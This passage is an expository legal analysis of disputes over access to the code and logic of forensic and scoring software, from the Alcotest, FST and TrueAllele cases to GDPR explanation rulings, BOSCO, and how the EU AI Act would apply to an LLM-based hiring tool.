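The worst fault occurred when a driver gave a third breath sample. The Alcotest normally takes two samples, measures each with infrared light and with a fuel cell, and reports the lowest of the four readings, truncated to two decimal places. If the samples disagree too much, the officer takes a third, which makes six readings. The programmer had reserved space for only four, and the program could lose the fuel-cell reading from the second sample. Suppose a driver's readings, infrared first, are 0.105 and 0.106, then 0.081 and 0.079, then 0.083 and 0.082. The first sample is out of line with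 the other two, so the machine should report 0.079 as 0.07. If the program loses that reading, it reports 0.081 as 0.08, which is enough to convict.

Draeger's own expert found this bug, and Brian Shaffer, the company's programmer, admitted responsibility for it. Shaffer also revealed a feature that both software houses reviewing the program had missed, despite having the full code. Fuel cells read low as they age. When the machine's self-test detects this, the program raises the driver's fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. If a driver's infrared reading is 0.086 and the fuel-cell reading is 0.078, the adjustment could add 0.002 and move the reported result from 0.07 to 0.08. Draeger had advertised the two measurements as completely independent, but the adjustment makes the fuel-cell reading depend partly on the infrared one. The court accepted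 the adjustment as a partial correction for a known error.

The defence's expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors. The court regarded most of them as matters of style, and concluded that only one of the four main issues, the third-breath bug, could produce a wrong result. Draeger had also switched off a feature that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error, but the court found no credible evidence that this had made any test result wrong.

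In March 2008 the court held that the Alcotest was reliable, subject to conditions. Prosecutors had to recalculate every pending three-sample result, which they could do because the printouts listed all six readings correctly. The State had to have the bug fixed and the error detection switched back on. It also had to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of annually and give detailed public notice of future software changes. Draeger had to offer training to defence lawyers at a reasonable cost.

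Before the code review, King had objected in the first report that the software accepted pairs of samples that disagreed by twice as much as they should. The court agreed and barred two-sample results outside the narrower range as proof of guilt, a condition that probably affected more drivers than any other.

In 2018 the same court accepted a finding that calibrating the machines without a thermometer traceable to national standards had undermined their reliability, a problem that reading the code would not have caught either. In *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* (2023), the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent the Alcotest's replacement to a special master too.

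### New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool

The Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) belonged to a public laboratory, New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which developed it in 2010 for DNA samples that mix several people's DNA. Such programs, known as probabilistic genotyping software, calculate a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

Here *E* is the DNA data, *Hp* is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample, and *Hd* is the defence's hypothesis that someone else did. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution's hypothesis. FST calculated a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome (loci) and multiplied the ratios together.

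The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory refused for years to let defence experts see the source code or run the program, even under a protective order. In *United States v. Johnson* (2016), a federal judge in Manhattan ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence under a protective order.

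The defence's experts reported a function that the laboratory had not disclosed. At each locus, the function added up the population frequencies of the detected genetic variants. If the total was 97% or more in any of four reference groups, it dropped the locus without notifying the user. The laboratory had added the function in 2011, soon after FST went into use, because errors in the data sometimes produced totals above 100%, which should be impossible.

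Dropping a locus can help or harm a suspect. Suppose fourteen loci together give a ratio of 4,000, and the fifteenth gives 0.1 because the suspect's variants are missing from the sample at that locus. The ratio for all fifteen is 400, which the laboratory called "strong" support for the prosecution's hypothesis. Without the fifteenth, the ratio is 4,000, which it called "very strong".

Eugene Lien, an assistant director at the laboratory, answered for the city in a June 2017 affidavit, saying the change had not affected the program's methodology and therefore did not have to go to the state commission that had approved FST. Matthews and colleagues tested that claim by running FST with the function on and off, using the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them, or 23.7%. It also skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in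 the sample. The researchers found no evidence that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage defendants, but thought it had been willing to put in sloppy fixes.

The research team was not neutral, since it included Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who works as a defence expert, and two lawyers from public defender organisations. But the code and the test mixtures came from the laboratory, and a change that discards data in almost a quarter of the test cases is hard to describe as leaving the methodology unchanged.

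Testing FST without reading its code could probably have shown that something was wrong. The laboratory had published its method, so a statistician with a working copy of the program could have calculated the ratios separately and looked for mismatches. Comparing the versions from before and after the change would have been easier. With either test, the statistician would have had to guess the 97% rule from the pattern of differences, whereas anyone who could read the code could find it in one short function. A single defendant's result would not have revealed the problem, because nobody knows the correct ratio. In practice the defence had less than black-box access, and Matthews and colleagues could run their test only because the judge had since made the code public.

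### TrueAllele in California and New Jersey

TrueAllele does a similar job to FST, but it is a commercial product, and crime laboratories pay a base fee of $60,000 for a licence. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, developed it over about twenty years, and it has about 170,000 lines of code.

Prosecutors in Los Angeles used TrueAllele against Martell Chubbs, who was charged in 2012 with a 1977 murder. An earlier laboratory had matched his DNA to a profile that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would share. Perlin reported that a match with Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidental match with an unrelated Black person. Chubbs asked for the code, pointing to the gap between the two figures and the lack of other evidence against him. The trial judge offered a protective order, but the prosecution still refused to hand over the code, so he excluded the TrueAllele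 results.

In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the California Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge's order to disclose the code. California law gives the owner of a trade secret a privilege to withhold it unless doing so would "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The court applied a test from civil cases that required Chubbs to give specific reasons why the code was relevant and necessary to his defence. His expert had declared that access was the only satisfactory way to assess the analysis, but had not explained how he would use the code or what it might reveal. Chubbs already had manuals, articles and patent documents, and Cybergenetics had offered to run extra tests on data that the defence supplied. The court also held that his right to confront witnesses did not entitle him to privileged material before trial. Chubbs pleaded no contest in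 2016 and received seven years and eight months, according to slides from Cybergenetics (2022). Another California appeal court refused access to a rival program, STRmix, according to Justia's summary of *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018).

New Jersey's privilege has almost the same wording, but the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reached the opposite result in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Traditional DNA analysis could not interpret the samples from the guns, but TrueAllele linked him to a revolver. Pickett asked for TrueAllele's source code before the trial judge decided whether the software was reliable enough to use in court.

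Cybergenetics and the State were willing to let a defence expert look at it, on terms that became the main dispute.

| | Terms offered to the defence | The appeal court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Who could read the code | An expert with no commercial, research or employment interest in competing products | Barring people with a commercial or employment interest was reasonable protection |
| Supervision | A company representative present, with video recording | Surveillance would impede the review |
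| Notes | Pen and paper only | A judge could require this to prevent copying, but it might be impractical for code |
| Running the code | No | The expert had explained why he needed to run and test it |
| Breach | Automatic liability of $1 million, with $3 million of insurance | It had found no precedent for automatic liability, and courts can punish breaches in other ways |

Perlin estimated in his own evidence that a person reading ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years to read the code. Under the terms offered, an expert who could only read it and copy out lines by hand would have learned very little before trial.

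The court ordered disclosure of the code, along with design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs, under a protective order whose details it left to the trial judge. It too required a specific showing of need. It considered whether the request had a rational basis, how precise it was, how a judge could protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. Adams, this time as Pickett's expert, had supplied a 24-page declaration on what he would examine and why. By then the court also had the history of FST and a binding precedent in *Chun*. These differences in preparation and timing seem to explain the different outcome more than the difference in law does.

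A Virginia court has also ordered Cybergenetics to provide TrueAllele's code, and the company has asked the court to reconsider. But the New Jersey judges in *Pickett* counted eighteen courts that had refused independent review of the software.

### Should criminal courts recognise the privilege?

Rebecca Wexler, who reported Glenn Rodríguez's story, made the fullest case against the privilege in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, a 2018 Stanford Law Review article. She argues that trade secrets should have no special privilege in criminal cases. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from improperly taking a business's secrets, and a defendant checking the evidence is not a competitor. Judges can already reject requests for irrelevant material and use protective orders to limit who sees the rest, so in her view a privilege adds little except the power to withhold relevant evidence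 that a court could have disclosed safely. She also thinks the privilege has little historical basis in criminal law.

*Chubbs* illustrates her point, since the trial judge had been ready to issue a protective order and the appeal court never found that one would fail. But Chubbs might not have got the code even without the privilege, because a judge could still have asked what his expert would do with it, and the expert had no good answer on record. In *Pickett*, the privilege did not prevent disclosure once the defence had answered that question.

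Vendors doubt that protective orders are safe enough. Perlin said that at least ten groups had developed similar software and that a competitor with his code could easily copy the product. Vendors have some reason to worry. The judge in *Johnson* later lifted the protective order on FST's code after requests from ProPublica and a Yale law clinic, and ProPublica published the code. Cybergenetics has customers to lose, unlike the city laboratory behind FST. However, *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021) states that Adams has inspected STRmix's code under federal protective orders, and STRmix was still a leading competitor of TrueAllele in 2021.

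### Can validation studies replace the code?

Perlin also replies that nobody needs the code, because validation studies show that the program works. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division counted 36 studies of TrueAllele. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. In a brief filed in the case, software experts Drs Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews added that correct results on the samples tested do not guarantee correct results on different ones. The version used on Pickett's samples was also newer than every study, as noted in another brief.

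Testing does find errors. The court acknowledged that it had done so in STRmix, but also cited STRmix as an example of what code review could reveal. Stephanie Davis Elson, the prosecutor, asked the court to reconsider, arguing that testing had uncovered the problems in both STRmix and FST. STRmix (2021) complained separately that briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. The prosecutor's argument is fair for STRmix but much weaker for FST, because Matthews and colleagues credit the defence's code review with revealing the function.

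The New Jersey judges thought that likelihood ratios were especially hard to validate. A laboratory can check a breath test against a blood sample, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to check against. Testing is still possible. If a program's probabilities are right, the average ratio among people who did not contribute to a sample is 1, because multiplying each ratio by Pr(E | Hd) gives Pr(E | Hp), and those probabilities add up to 1. So at most one non-contributor in *k* should get a ratio of *k* or more. Testers can check whether high ratios turn up too often by comparing known mixtures with enough non-contributors.

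Matthews and colleagues compared 40 mixtures with 700 non-contributors. Those 28,000 comparisons allow a reasonable check on ratios in the thousands, but nobody could check a ratio of 1.62 quintillion this way. Ratios that large depend heavily on the program's assumptions. In Cybergenetics's own slides on the Chubbs data, STRmix produced a ratio about 66 times smaller than TrueAllele's, and another program, LRmix, produced one of about 5 billion. All three ratios pointed towards Chubbs, which supports Perlin's conclusion but not his exact number.

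*Chun* is the most favorable episode for the vendors, because a full review of the code left the main finding from black-box testing intact. It also exposed a weakness in such testing, since a machine can read every known sample correctly and still mishandle a third breath. A tester who thought to force third samples and recalculate the printed results could have found that bug. FST is the least favorable episode, because the laboratory changed the program after the commission had approved it, and no one could rely on the validation study for the changed version until someone ran the mixtures again.

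Defendants therefore have good reason to ask for a working copy and the change log as well as the code. Their expert can use the working copy to test the version that produced the evidence, and the change log to find which of the 170,000 lines the vendor altered after validation.

### Legislation

Congress has considered a rule much like Wexler's. Representative Mark Takano introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, and again in 2021 and 2024. It would stop anyone from using a trade secret privilege to withhold evidence from the defence in a criminal case, and would set up federal testing standards for forensic software. Each bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and as of 2026 no such federal law is in force. Since 2019, a narrower Idaho law has prevented the makers and users of pretrial risk assessment tools from citing trade secrecy to block a criminal defendant's discovery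 requests. California and New Jersey still have statutory trade secret privileges with an exception for injustice, which their courts applied very differently to the same program.

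## The Austrian credit score and the EU right to an explanation

In the American cases, people could realistically ask how a program worked only once they were in litigation, but people in the European Union can ask the company directly. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them.

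Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

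The text does not specify how much information is "meaningful" or what happens when a company says the logic is a trade secret. Both questions reached the EU's highest court in a dispute over a cheap phone contract.

### CK and the €10 phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to tell her more than it already had. According to the data protection site datenschutz notizen, it wanted to protect the calculation logic and the exact data sources.

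So far it had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The decision became final, but it got CK nowhere. The agency gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, refused because it thought the agency had already done enough. CK challenged the city's refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court, which then had to work out exactly what the agency must hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed as a minimum:

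- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency gave CK on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score.

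With the four minimum items, CK could redo the calculation. The list of other scores would help her test whether the formula was the real one. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of four factors. CK's result gives one equation with four unknown weights, so the agency could invent many formulas that fit it. An invented formula would also have to reproduce the other scores on the list, and four people with sufficiently different data are enough to determine all four weights. But CK would also need those people's data, which the GDPR protects too.

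The Vienna court wanted such a check because it saw clear signs that the agency had given CK false information. That information, which included a score, showed her to have very good credit, yet the assessment behind the operator's refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The judges reasoned that if CK could not verify what she was told, her right would be useless, because any company could answer such a request with false information.

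### What the EU court held

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025. Its main holdings are in these paragraphs of the judgment:

| Paragraph | Holding |
|---|---|
| 58 | The person has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. |
| 59 | A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. |
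| 61 | The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining. |
| 62 | For a profile like CK's, the national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. |
| 74 | If the information is likely to contain trade secrets, it must go to the supervisory authority or court, which balances the competing rights and interests. |
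| 75 | A national law may not decide that balance in advance by excluding access, as a rule, wherever a trade secret is at stake. |
| 76 | The company must therefore hand over what it says is secret, and the authority or court determines how much the person may see. |

The judges drew the phrase in paragraph 58 from a comparison of the GDPR's language versions. Where the English has "logic", the Czech and Polish have words for "procedure" and "principles", and the judges treated the versions as complementary. They also reasoned from the purpose of the right to an explanation, since people who don't know the reasons for a decision can't make much use of their right to contest it.

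The word "actually" is important for CK because the agency had told her about a good score that came from equal weighting, but the operator had acted on a bad one. The court held that CK could obtain the bad profile as her personal data (paragraph 64), and that the agency had to explain how it had reached that result and why it differed from the good score (paragraph 65).

The court did not adopt the expert's list. It quoted official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm, so CK had no automatic right to the formula. She had no automatic right to the other people's scores either, but these could go to the judge, who might then release all or part of them to her. Under the judgment, the agency owes CK an explanation she can understand, and if secrecy prevents her from verifying it, a court or regulator is responsible for doing so.

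Under the European procedure, the secret first goes to an official, whereas the protective order in *Flores v. Stanford* let the prisoners' lawyers and their chosen expert read the COMPAS models themselves. Data protection authorities can already demand whatever information they need and must keep it confidential, so a company should find it harder to argue that disclosure would ruin it. But the official may not understand the information. The Vienna court thought it needed an expert just to specify what should be disclosed about a credit score.

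### How the maker of a score became a decision-maker

The phone operator turned CK away, so it isn't obvious why Dun & Bradstreet should have to explain the decision. The reason comes from an earlier German case before the CJEU, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved.

A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

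The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw that if only the lender made an automated decision, as this argument implied, then only the lender had to explain the logic, which it didn't know. SCHUFA knew the logic but would have no duty to explain it. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The facts made this easier to hold because, as the court noted, an insufficient SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

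A score that a loan officer only glances at among other papers would be a harder case. The case of a general-purpose model's developer is harder still. SCHUFA scored OQ itself and sent the result to someone who used it, whereas a developer that supplies a language model to a bank may never know that a particular applicant exists, because the bank runs the model on its applicants itself.

### What Austrian courts did next

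The Federal Administrative Court applied the new case law on 28 May 2025, in a complaint by someone other than CK. The credit agency had denied making any automated decisions, but the proceedings showed that it had given companies a rating of 2.02 for the complainant and a "traffic light" score of 2, which meant very good credit.

By then the agency had given a partial account of its method, recorded in an earlier order in the same case, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024). Income, payment behaviour and line of business mattered most. A clean payment record and a licence to practise certain occupations gave a person a score between 1 and 3, and socio-demographic data then separated people within that range. For example, the agency assumed that young people were more likely to default and gave them a higher (worse) score. It claimed that the detailed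 calculation was a trade secret.

Anyone can understand that account, but it gives only the direction of each factor's effect, not the size. A young person could not tell from it whether their age had moved the rating by 0.02 or 0.9, or whether a different age would have changed a company's decision.

The trade publication PPC Land reports that the court rejected the secrecy claim because the agency had not specified which information was secret and, despite the judges' repeated requests, had not submitted it for them to weigh. The court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. Under this approach, a company that wants to rely on secrecy must at least show its secret to the judge, which neither Northpointe nor Draeger had to do at first.

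In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority ruled on a case in which an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, had rejected a customer within minutes after the credit agency KSV1870 gave the customer a "RiskIndicator" of 403. According to PPC Land, the score meant a 3.53% chance of default within twelve months, or about one in 28. The privacy group noyb, which pursued the complaint, announced in *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025) that the authority had found the scoring unlawful and barred KSV1870 from repeating it without the customer's consent. Both companies had to explain themselves, which makes sense because an explanation of how KSV1870 reached 403 would not tell the customer why the supplier considered that risk too high.

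On 11 June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside all or part of two Federal Administrative Court rulings from November 2025. Each ruling had favoured a person who wanted to know more about a credit score. The two cases are easy to confuse, but they concern different rights.

#### Proof of a concrete decision (Ra 2026/04/0002)

This case was about Article 15(1)(h). A mail-order company had looked up a customer's credit score in April 2019. Such companies use these scores to decide whether someone may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score can trigger an automatic refusal. The data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain the logic behind the score, and the Federal Administrative Court dismissed the agency's appeal because the score was a decisive factor in how the company treated its customers.

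The credit agency objected that an explanation should require an actual decision, not just the possibility that its score had influenced one "somehow, somewhere, sometime". The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) agreed, because the lower court had made no findings about whether the mail-order company took a concrete automated decision about this customer, or what effect it had. Without those findings, the court could not determine whether the score had strongly influenced a decision, or whether that decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on the customer. The general importance of scores that companies pay for could not replace the missing findings.

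CK and the KSV1870 complainant would both easily pass this test, since each had a refusal and a score that led to it. The test is much harder for someone who only notices that "pay by invoice" is missing from a checkout page, and who may not know that anybody looked up a score. The mail-order group in this case also had its own internal credit agency, so even a customer who could prove a refusal might not know whose score had caused it. The May 2025 ruling might also have come out differently under this test, because the complainant had very good scores.

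The requirement follows fairly naturally from Article 22, which is about decisions and their effects. But it means that people may need some of the information they are asking for to show that they are entitled to it. German courts have eased part of this burden. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the Bayreuth regional court presumed that a company which pays for a credit agency's services lets the score strongly influence its decision, unless someone proves otherwise. That presumption would help link the score to a decision, but it would not supply the missing evidence that there was a decision. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), a Munich appeal court was closer to the Austrian position and refused to prohibit scoring when the claimant had not shown a decision that substantially rested on the score.

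#### Statistical parameters (Ra 2026/04/0001)

The other case was about the general right to see one's own personal data, which is in the opening words of Article 15(1). A man had asked a credit agency for the statistical values it used to calculate his score. He argued that they were his personal data because the agency had picked them according to his age and place of residence. The Federal Administrative Court agreed and ordered disclosure.

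The Supreme Administrative Court reversed this, PPC Land reports. It held that a score, or any other probability that an agency assigns to a named person, is that person's data whether or not it is accurate. General economic statistics are not personal data, even when an agency uses them in a calculation about someone, because the same value may apply to many people. The judges expressly did not decide whether an agency must disclose such values as part of the "logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h), a question that was the subject of parallel proceedings.

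Neither ruling holds that scoring methods are secret. Someone with proof of an automated refusal can still demand an explanation, which might have to include the statistics. PPC Land also reports that a Wiesbaden court ordered SCHUFA to give an individual explanation of the factors behind a score of 85.96%. The European Commission has proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, but in December 2025 Austria's data protection authority expected negotiations on the package containing the proposal to take at least two to three years (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

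### BOSCO and the source code of a public authority

A September 2025 decision by Spain's Supreme Court went further than any of these rulings. It ordered the government to hand over the source code of BOSCO, a program that belongs to the ministry responsible for energy. Electricity suppliers use BOSCO to check whether an applicant qualifies for a vulnerable consumer's discount on their bill.

Civio, a citizens' foundation, asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, code and any other material showing how it worked. In 2019 Spain's transparency council granted everything except the code. Two courts upheld that refusal, and the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) recounts their reasons. The courts held that a public body can own intellectual property in its software like anyone else. They also accepted a government technician's warning that attackers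 could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach connected databases, which hold tax records and information about disabilities and gender-based violence.

The State's lawyer also argued that BOSCO was only a tool, and that nobody needed its code to challenge a refusal of the discount because every refusal remained an administrative act that a court could review. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had reasoned similarly when it told Loomis that he could dispute his score without seeing the formula. The argument is stronger in Spain, because the law sets out the conditions for the discount and a judge can apply them afresh. But it relies on people appealing, and if the program misapplied a condition to thousands of applicants, most would probably assume that the computer was right.

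The Supreme Court weighed the competing interests and ruled for Civio. A published summary, the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), describes access to public information as a constitutional right that individuals can enforce against public authorities.

| | CK's credit score | BOSCO |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the secret | A private credit agency | A government ministry |
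| Who asked | The person the agency had scored | A foundation, in the public interest |
| Legal basis | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Spain's transparency law |
| What the requester is entitled to | An intelligible account of how the agency reached the result | The source code |
| Need to show a decision about oneself | Yes | No |

At the hearing, Civio said it would settle for just the lines of code that determine the decision, so that it could compare the program's conditions with those in the law. This is about the best case for disclosing code, because the correct conditions are public and a programmer can check the program against them line by line. No statute sets the correct weight for age in a private credit score, so reading a credit agency's code would show what the agency does but not whether it is wrong.

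The dispute in *BOSCO* concerned only source code. If the ministry had trained a neural network to identify vulnerable consumers, the criteria would have been in the weights rather than the code. A later applicant who wanted weights would have to persuade a court that the same reasoning covers them.

### Applying the rules to a neural network

The European cases so far have involved conventional scores. If a bank's neural network refuses a loan with no real human involvement, paragraph 61 prevents the bank from answering that the network is too complicated to explain. But under paragraph 59, the bank does not owe the applicant a mechanistic explanation. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes is the sort of detailed description the court thought would not help an ordinary person.

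The easiest way to comply would be to state how different data would have changed the result, as paragraph 62 describes. But such a statement can reveal little. Whether the lender used network A or network B, it could truthfully tell the applicant with three years in the job and one missed payment that one more year in the job would have secured the loan.

Suppose an applicant has two years in the job and nine missed payments. Network A gives a score of −5 and network B gives 5.5, and both scores lead to a refusal. A lender using network B could truthfully say that one more year in the job would have raised the score to 6. It would be equally true that one more missed payment would have done so. If the lender gave only the first explanation, it would have said nothing false, but the applicant would never learn that the network raises the score for missed payments.

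An expert working for the court could check any statement about what different data would have done without seeing the weights. Black-box access is enough, as long as the expert can query the same version of the network that made the decision. With two inputs, the expert could try every plausible combination in a few minutes. With a language model that reads a job history or a year of bank statements, there are far more possible changes than anyone could test, so the expert would mostly be checking the changes the company chose to mention.

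Black-box testing cannot settle some claims, and for these a mechanistic explanation could matter legally. Article 22(4) prohibits automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions. Suppose a lender's model reads bank statements, and the lender says that the model takes no account of health. An expert deletes an applicant's pharmacy payments and the score goes up. The model may have inferred from the payments that the applicant was ill, or it may only have treated them as spending that left the applicant with less money, which would be proper. The scores alone may not separate the two explanations. With access to the activations, the expert could train a probe to see whether the model represents illness, and then use patching to test whether the score depends on that representation.

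Paragraph 58 requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so a court has reason to care whether an explanation is accurate. A bank could ask its language model to justify a refusal and forward the reply to the applicant. The reply would probably be concise and intelligible, but a model's stated reasons may not match the computations that produced its answer. If the applicant disputes those reasons, a judge has to decide whether the bank's account is true, which may require an experiment on the model rather than a calculation.

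No court seems to have decided whether weights count as the personal data of the people a model assesses. The Austrian ruling on statistical parameters suggests that they usually would not, because weights, like the general statistics in that case, are the same for every applicant. An applicant therefore probably couldn't obtain them through the ordinary right to see one's own data. It is less clear whether activations count, because the model computes them from one person's information, and an activation that encodes an estimate of that person's risk looks rather like a score.

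A more basic difficulty with paragraph 74 is that it requires the company to give the judge its alleged secrets, which the company may not have. Dun & Bradstreet and SCHUFA had calculated the scores themselves, so they had something to hand over. Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation from the deployer, but a bank that rents a closed model cannot give a judge the weights, because it has never had them and the supplier keeps them on its own servers.

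## A hiring decision made with a vendor's model: who owes what

An employer often has two companies between itself and a model's weights, unlike a bank that rents a closed model from one supplier. Suppose a warehouse company is recruiting a shift supervisor and screens applications with a software vendor's tool. The tool sends each application to another company's closed large language model. One applicant spent 14 months out of work while she had medical treatment. Her CV shows the gap but not the reason.

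The tool retrieves the job description and the company's hiring guidelines and puts them into a prompt with her CV and instructions to return a score out of 100 and a short justification. The model returns a score of 54 and a justification that includes a lack of recent experience. The company's cut-off is 60. A recruiter looks at the score and the justification and rejects her.

### What it would take to explain the rejection

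Someone would have to rerun the same model on the same input to explain this score mechanistically, because developers don't normally store the activations from every request. Contracts vary, but the four parties in an arrangement like this one would typically hold the following.

| Item | Applicant | Employer | Vendor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Received it in the prompt |
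| Retrieved documents | Only the public job advert | Wrote them, but may not know which passages the tool used | Yes, if it keeps logs | Received them in the prompt |
| Exact prompt | No | Rarely | Yes, if it keeps logs | Received it, but may have deleted it |
| Sampling settings | No | Rarely | Yes | Received them with the prompt |
| Model version | No | Rarely | The name it requested | The exact version that ran |
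| Weights | No | No | No | Yes, if it keeps old versions |
| Activations | No | No | No | Can recompute them from the items above |
| Cut-off score | No | Yes | Usually | No |
| What the recruiter did | No | Yes | Perhaps a record of clicks | No |

The sampling settings are included because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the vendor sent the same prompt 20 times and got scores from 49 to 62, an honest explanation of the applicant's score would have to include chance as a factor.

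The prompt is worth checking before anyone looks at the weights. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that a deployed system rarely consists of a single model, and that failures can come from data collection or from the way the parts fit together. The tool might have retrieved guidelines for a different job that requires two years of unbroken employment, and added them to the prompt. In that case the model followed the prompt, and anyone who read it could see what went wrong.

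If the prompt is fine, the vendor can still learn a lot through black-box access. It could close the gap in the CV, change nothing else and run the prompt again. Suppose the average score over many runs rises from 54 to 63. That would mean the gap lowered the applicant's score by about nine points and lost her the job. But the model may have treated the gap as missing experience, which is the reason it gave and an ordinary hiring criterion, or it may have inferred that she had been ill, which could be disability discrimination. Finding out which it did may take probing and patching, which only the developer can do.

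### The EU AI Act's division of duties

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates among its high-risk systems. The vendor is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is its deployer. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is a separate category with its own duties.

| Article | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe | Applies from |
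|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 and Annex XII | Developer | Vendor | Documentation about the model | 2 August 2025 |
| 25(4) | Developer and vendor | Each other | A written agreement on information and technical access | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Vendor | Employer | Instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Employer | Applicant, for the notice | Notice that it uses the system; it must also keep logs | 2 December 2027 |
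| 86 | Employer | Applicant | An explanation of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and moved them to December 2027. But the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86, which requires employers to give explanations, is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, employers have owed explanations since August 2026, 16 months before vendors have to give them instructions. An employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the section that classifies them applies, and the timetable doesn't resolve this. Tools already on the market may be exempt for longer under a grace period whose scope the amendment also clarified, according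 to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

#### From the developer to the vendor

Annex XII sets the minimum that a developer must tell companies that build on its model. This includes the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. All of this is outside-the-box material that describes the model in general, so a vendor could have every item and still not know how the model read one CV. Article 53 also preserves the developer's trade secrets.

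Article 25 may be more useful. Paragraph 4, as amended, requires the vendor and the developer to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, "technical access and other assistance" that the vendor needs to comply with the Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). According to the think tank CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), the purpose is to make sure that providers who rely on other companies' components can meet their own obligations.

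Technical access could in principle include activations, or a patching experiment that the developer runs on request. But the agreement only has to cover what the vendor needs to meet its own duties, and the duty to explain a decision belongs to the employer, which is not a party to the agreement. If the vendor asked for activations to help the warehouse company answer its applicant, the developer could fairly say that Article 25 doesn't oblige it to provide them.

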